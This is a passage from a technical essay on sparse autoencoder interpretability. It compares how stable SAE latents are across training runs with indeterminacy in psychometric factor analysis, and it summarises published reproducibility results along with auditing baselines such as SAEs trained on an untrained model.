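None of these methods can separate features that always occur together, because they need examples in which one occurs without the other. Sometimes the training texts are too narrow, and a broader collection would fix the problem. For example, physics articles might mention Germans only as scientists, while ordinary news would also mention them in other roles. If two properties occur together in all text, the language model itself is unlikely to have learned to represent them separately.

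Hierarchy is a one-sided version of the same problem. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so the combinations that contain "short" always contain both features. The "starts with S" feature can still be isolated, because other words have it. Peng and colleagues give an identity that shows what remains open. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions for "starts with S" and "short", with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

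$$z_1f_1+z_2f_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)f_1+z_2(f_2-\lambda f_1).$$

The two latents on both sides fire on the same tokens as before, but the direction for "short" now contains a negative amount of "starts with S". With $\lambda=1$ and the original directions at right angles, its cosine similarity with $f_1$ is −0.71. The data can thus determine when the "short" feature is active but not its direction. Their theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery of only the firing patterns. An auditor who steers the model with such a latent might suppress "starts with S" without knowing why.

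Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, each take up one of the $K$ active features allowed on nearly every token. They may also be close to normally distributed, in which case the rotational indeterminacy returns. If 20 dense features were independent and normal, 190 rotation angles would remain undetermined, however many texts the auditor collected. Dorrell attributes the dense pairs of opposite latents that researchers find in SAEs to the training objective, so such latents aren't good evidence about the model's own features.

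Finally, the theorems apply to exact or nearly optimal solutions, which real training doesn't provide. The standard encoder is a single linear step followed by a cut-off, which may miss the sparsest code even for the right dictionary. Reconstruction error also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an SAE leaves 10% of an activation's squared length unexplained, so that $\varepsilon\approx0.32$ for an activation of length 1. With $\gamma=0.55$, two codes could differ by $2\varepsilon/\gamma\approx1.15$, which is more than the length of the activation. This bound is too loose to be useful, although the codes may be closer than it requires. Agreement between real training runs therefore has to be measured, because the theorems don't guarantee it.

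### Fixed loadings and a factor that is still undetermined

Factor analysis has another indeterminacy even after the rotation is fixed. Item scores never determine a person's exact value on the factor, because each score also contains an error. With four items and one factor, each person has five unknowns (the factor value and four errors) but only four scores.

Let $\hat\eta$ be the best linear prediction of a factor $\eta$ from the items, and let $R^2$ be the share of the factor's variance that it predicts. If the factor has variance 1, then

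$$\eta=\hat\eta+u,$$

where the remainder $u$ has variance $1-R^2$ and is uncorrelated with every item. Now reverse the sign of the remainder to get $\eta^*=\hat\eta-u$. This variable has the same variance as $\eta$ and the same covariance with every item, so it has the same loadings and fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two is

$$R^2-(1-R^2)=2R^2-1,$$

and no two valid versions of the factor can have a lower one. For an $R^2$ of 0.7 it is 0.4, and for an $R^2$ of 0.5 it is 0. Two researchers could agree on every loading and still have in mind factors that rank people quite differently.

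For the nine San Francisco probes, the general factor's $R^2$ is 0.74, which equals omega hierarchical here because all the loadings are the same. Two valid versions of the city factor could therefore have a correlation as low as 0.48. Using 90 probes for the same three contexts raises this minimum to 0.61, and no number of probes for those contexts can raise it above 0.62. Adding contexts helps more. With twelve contexts and three probes for each, the minimum is 0.84.

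None of this affects the computed value of an SAE latent. Once the encoder is trained, the latent has a definite value for each token, so two auditors who run the same SAE on the same text get the same numbers.

If an auditor infers the feature behind the latent from a set of detectors, different versions of the feature can fit them, just as different versions of an ability can fit a psychologist's test questions. A feature for San Francisco and a feature for the whole Bay Area might fit the nine probes about equally well. But the auditor also has the full activations, which must contain a feature for later layers to use it. Repeating both earlier checks on the San Francisco latent, with texts about Oakland or Berkeley as the new context, would help to distinguish the two candidates.

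## Ninety-six dictionaries trained on the same activations

Researchers measure how well training runs agree by training the same SAE repeatedly and comparing the results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and learned from the same billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order.

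### How often a latent reappears

Take one latent from one of the SAEs, with decoder direction $d_i$. It reappears in another SAE if any direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with $d_i$. Its estimated reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs in which this happens:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Bigl\{\max_j\cos\bigl(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\bigr)\ge0.7\Bigr\}.$$

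Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, with an average reappearance probability of about 0.75. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

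Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Typical examples are a latent for words that start with "Tro" (unstable) and a latent for the phrase "no longer" (stable). GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

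The model also seems to lose little without the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Combining runs worked better. The researchers pooled the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. However, the brief training made some of its directions less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help a little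 with reconstruction.

### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

If a latent has no match in other runs, its direction could be noise, or the other SAEs could cover the same region of activation space with different directions. The second possibility resembles rotational indeterminacy, where the data determine the plane of the factors but not the axes within it.

To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the unstable directions occupy. They put the directions in a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, and divided each by their sum to get shares $p_k$. The effective rank is

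$$\text{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Bigr).$$

The effective rank is $m$ if the directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. For sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450–500 (0.59–0.65 of the full 768 dimensions), compared with roughly 620 (0.80–0.81) for stable latents.

The unstable directions also span a similar subspace across SAEs. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable directions accounted for another SAE's unstable directions almost as well as that SAE's own main dimensions did. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their directions worked about equally well on the others, with an F1 score of around 0.7.

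This is good evidence that the unstable latents aren't pure noise, but a 500-dimensional subspace is a much looser constraint than a plane. In a 768-dimensional space, even a random subspace of that size would contain about 65% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, so an auditor who knows the subspace still knows very little about any one latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data to check that a shared subspace could cause instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and made each activation the sum of eight of them. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Across runs, SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The uniqueness theorems don't cover these 20 features, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

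But rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so four evenly spaced directions would match every direction in a plane. If each run had placed 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had a match. Most of the learned directions therefore probably lie partly outside it. The researchers report that the learned subspaces were more similar than expected by chance, which is a weaker result than full recovery of the plane.

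The true features were still partly recoverable from the SAE's errors. When exactly one unstable latent is active and the SAE gets the rest of the activation right, adding that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error gives a vector close to the true feature in the plane. Clustering these corrected vectors brought the unstable directions closer to the true features. But this requires knowing how many features to look for, and that number is unknown in a real model.

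Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one possible mechanism for unstable latents and haven't proved that it explains all of them. Features with several dimensions, such as the weekday circle, could also make latents unstable, since an SAE can cover a curve with many different sets of directions.

### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people and want to know whether the same factors appear in both. Their standard measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt introduced in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker made popular. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ on a factor in the two groups, it is

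$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of the two columns of loadings, the same measure SAE researchers apply to decoder directions. But psychologists use stricter thresholds. They commonly read a value of 0.85–0.94 as fair similarity and treat two factors as the same only at 0.95 or above.

One reason is that questionnaires can easily produce high values. Suppose the loadings of four items are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other. The order is reversed, yet the coefficient is 0.94, because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Decoder directions have hundreds of entries of both signs. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14, so a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance.

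A cosine similarity of 0.7 is still weak evidence that two directions are the same. At 0.7, one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, compared with 72% at 0.85 and 90% at 0.95. A cut-off of 0.85 would exclude the match between a latent for blue and one for blue squares, which barely passes the 0.7 cut-off.

When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type of SAE they tried, though the types kept roughly the same order. The stable share is especially sensitive to the threshold because a latent has to match in nearly every run. A latent with a 99% chance of matching in each run almost always qualifies as stable. If a stricter threshold reduces that chance to 93%, the latent qualifies only about 20% of the time.

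### Why the published rates differ

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported more pessimistic results. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and only 30% between two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

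Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, where they report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They argue that interpretability research should prioritize consistency between runs, because otherwise researchers have to relabel the latents for every new SAE, and any mechanism described in terms of latents may depend on the random seed.

| Source | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
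|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Latents that match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Average chance of a match in another run | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Latents shared with one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 | Latents shared with one other run | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | 16,384 | Average cosine between paired directions | 0.80 |

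The figure of 0.80 is the average cosine between paired latents, not a share of latents. Song and colleagues pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. If four latents have cosines of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 with their counterparts, the average is 0.75, but only half of them pass a threshold of 0.7 and only a quarter pass 0.85. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports both an average cosine and two kinds of matching rate.

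Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues. They pair the latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings match it to the same counterpart with cosines of at least 0.7. Both groups compared one-to-one pairing with taking the nearest direction and found little difference.

The choice of activations probably matters too. For Pythia-160M SAEs with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents at layer 7 matched in at least 95% of runs. Paulo and Belrose's figure was 42%, even though they required a match in only one run. Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single component of the sixth layer.

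Dictionary size also affects stability, but the effect varies between models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-latent SAE five times, and on average 93% of the latents matched between runs. Quadrupling the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents barely changed the stable share in the GPT-2 SAEs at layer 7, but it raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in Pythia at the same layer.

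*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule can matter for a single pair of SAEs, one trained on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and the other on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 83% of latents, but only 29% also had both cosines above 0.7. Shared starting weights may have inflated the 83%. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

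The results also differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs above standard ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Many of the latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs fired very rarely, and rare latents tend to agree poorly. Among their TopK latents, the average cosine ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Differences in training therefore probably explain the conflicting rankings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

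### Whether stable latents are atomic

Reproducibility is easier to check than unidimensionality because it needs no detectors or texts, but it can't replace a unidimensionality test, since a composed latent can recur in every run. Suppose a small dictionary has room for only one latent to cover pets, cats and dogs. According to Peng and colleagues, the best direction for that latent is a mixture of all three, given by a principal component of the data. The mixture depends on the data rather than the random seed, so separate runs should tend to find the same one.

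Some ways of making SAEs more stable may even make them less atomic. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each latent:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
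| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Its penalty is also the one that favours a single blue-square latent over separate latents for blue and square. If that makes the composed latent the best solution, we should expect it to appear in run after run.

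The number of active latents raises the same problem. TopK SAEs with 32 active latents had a stable share of 62%, compared with 50% for those with 80. But Peng and colleagues attribute composed latents to having too few active latents, so an auditor who chose the most stable setting might get the most composed latents.

Atomic features can also fail the stability test. The 20 features in the artificial plane were all real, but their latents rarely reappeared. Song and colleagues found that spare latents can cause this too. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the best match for each true feature had an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each run had found the true features, but several latents could plausibly match one feature, and the choice among them differed between runs.

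Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, report that stability and monosemanticity have a rank correlation of 0.71, which sounds like evidence in favour of using stability as a test. But they use "stability" for something else. Their measure describes a single dictionary and involves no second training run. It is based on a sufficient condition for a sparse code to be unique,

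$$\mu<\frac{1}{2K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of active latents and $\mu$ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between two directions after a rescaling of the space. Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition in full. The score is therefore the largest share $q$ for which the condition still holds when $\mu$ and $K$ only have to cover a share $q$ of the pairs of directions and of the inputs.

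This score depends heavily on the number of active latents. With 50 active, the cosine has to be below $1/99$, or about 0.01. TopK SAEs with this setting mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5. An SAE with the same directions and fewer active latents would score higher.

Each of the 40 data points is also an average for one type of SAE on one model and data set, so the correlation isn't across individual latents. To score monosemanticity, Hu and colleagues sampled ten latents at each layer or other extraction point, and for each latent they measured the largest share of up to ten activating inputs that fitted a single concept. The result suggests that types of SAE with more distinct directions tend to have more coherent latents, but it doesn't show that an individual latent that recurs is more coherent. A blue-square latent would also get a perfect score for monosemanticity.

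Even a reproducible direction may not have the same effect in every SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether pairs of latents with close directions also had matching effects on the model's output, using 2,560 pairs in each of three settings with vision models. The effects matched in 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs. None of the 3,200 control pairs that involved an SAE with a random decoder passed, so the matches are meaningful.

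Stability is still useful for deciding which latents to audit. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionary are stable, and for these an auditor can find matching latents from several runs to use as test items. An unstable latent would have almost no matches, and whatever the auditor learned about it would probably not apply to the next SAE.

### SAEs for an untrained model

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. This model has learned nothing from text, so its SAEs should contain no learned features. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, while SAEs for the trained model kept a large group of stable latents.

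Automatic descriptions would not have reliably revealed the difference, because descriptions of latents from the random model could still score highly at predicting which texts activate them. Presumably this is because even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a latent can fire consistently on a particular word or fragment, which a judge can describe accurately.

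The control serves much the same purpose as the random data in parallel analysis. Latents can correlate because of patterns in the texts, whether or not the model has learned anything. A factor-based audit should therefore include the same unidimensionality test on latents from an untrained copy of the model. If those latents pass about as often, a pass is weak evidence about the features of the trained model.
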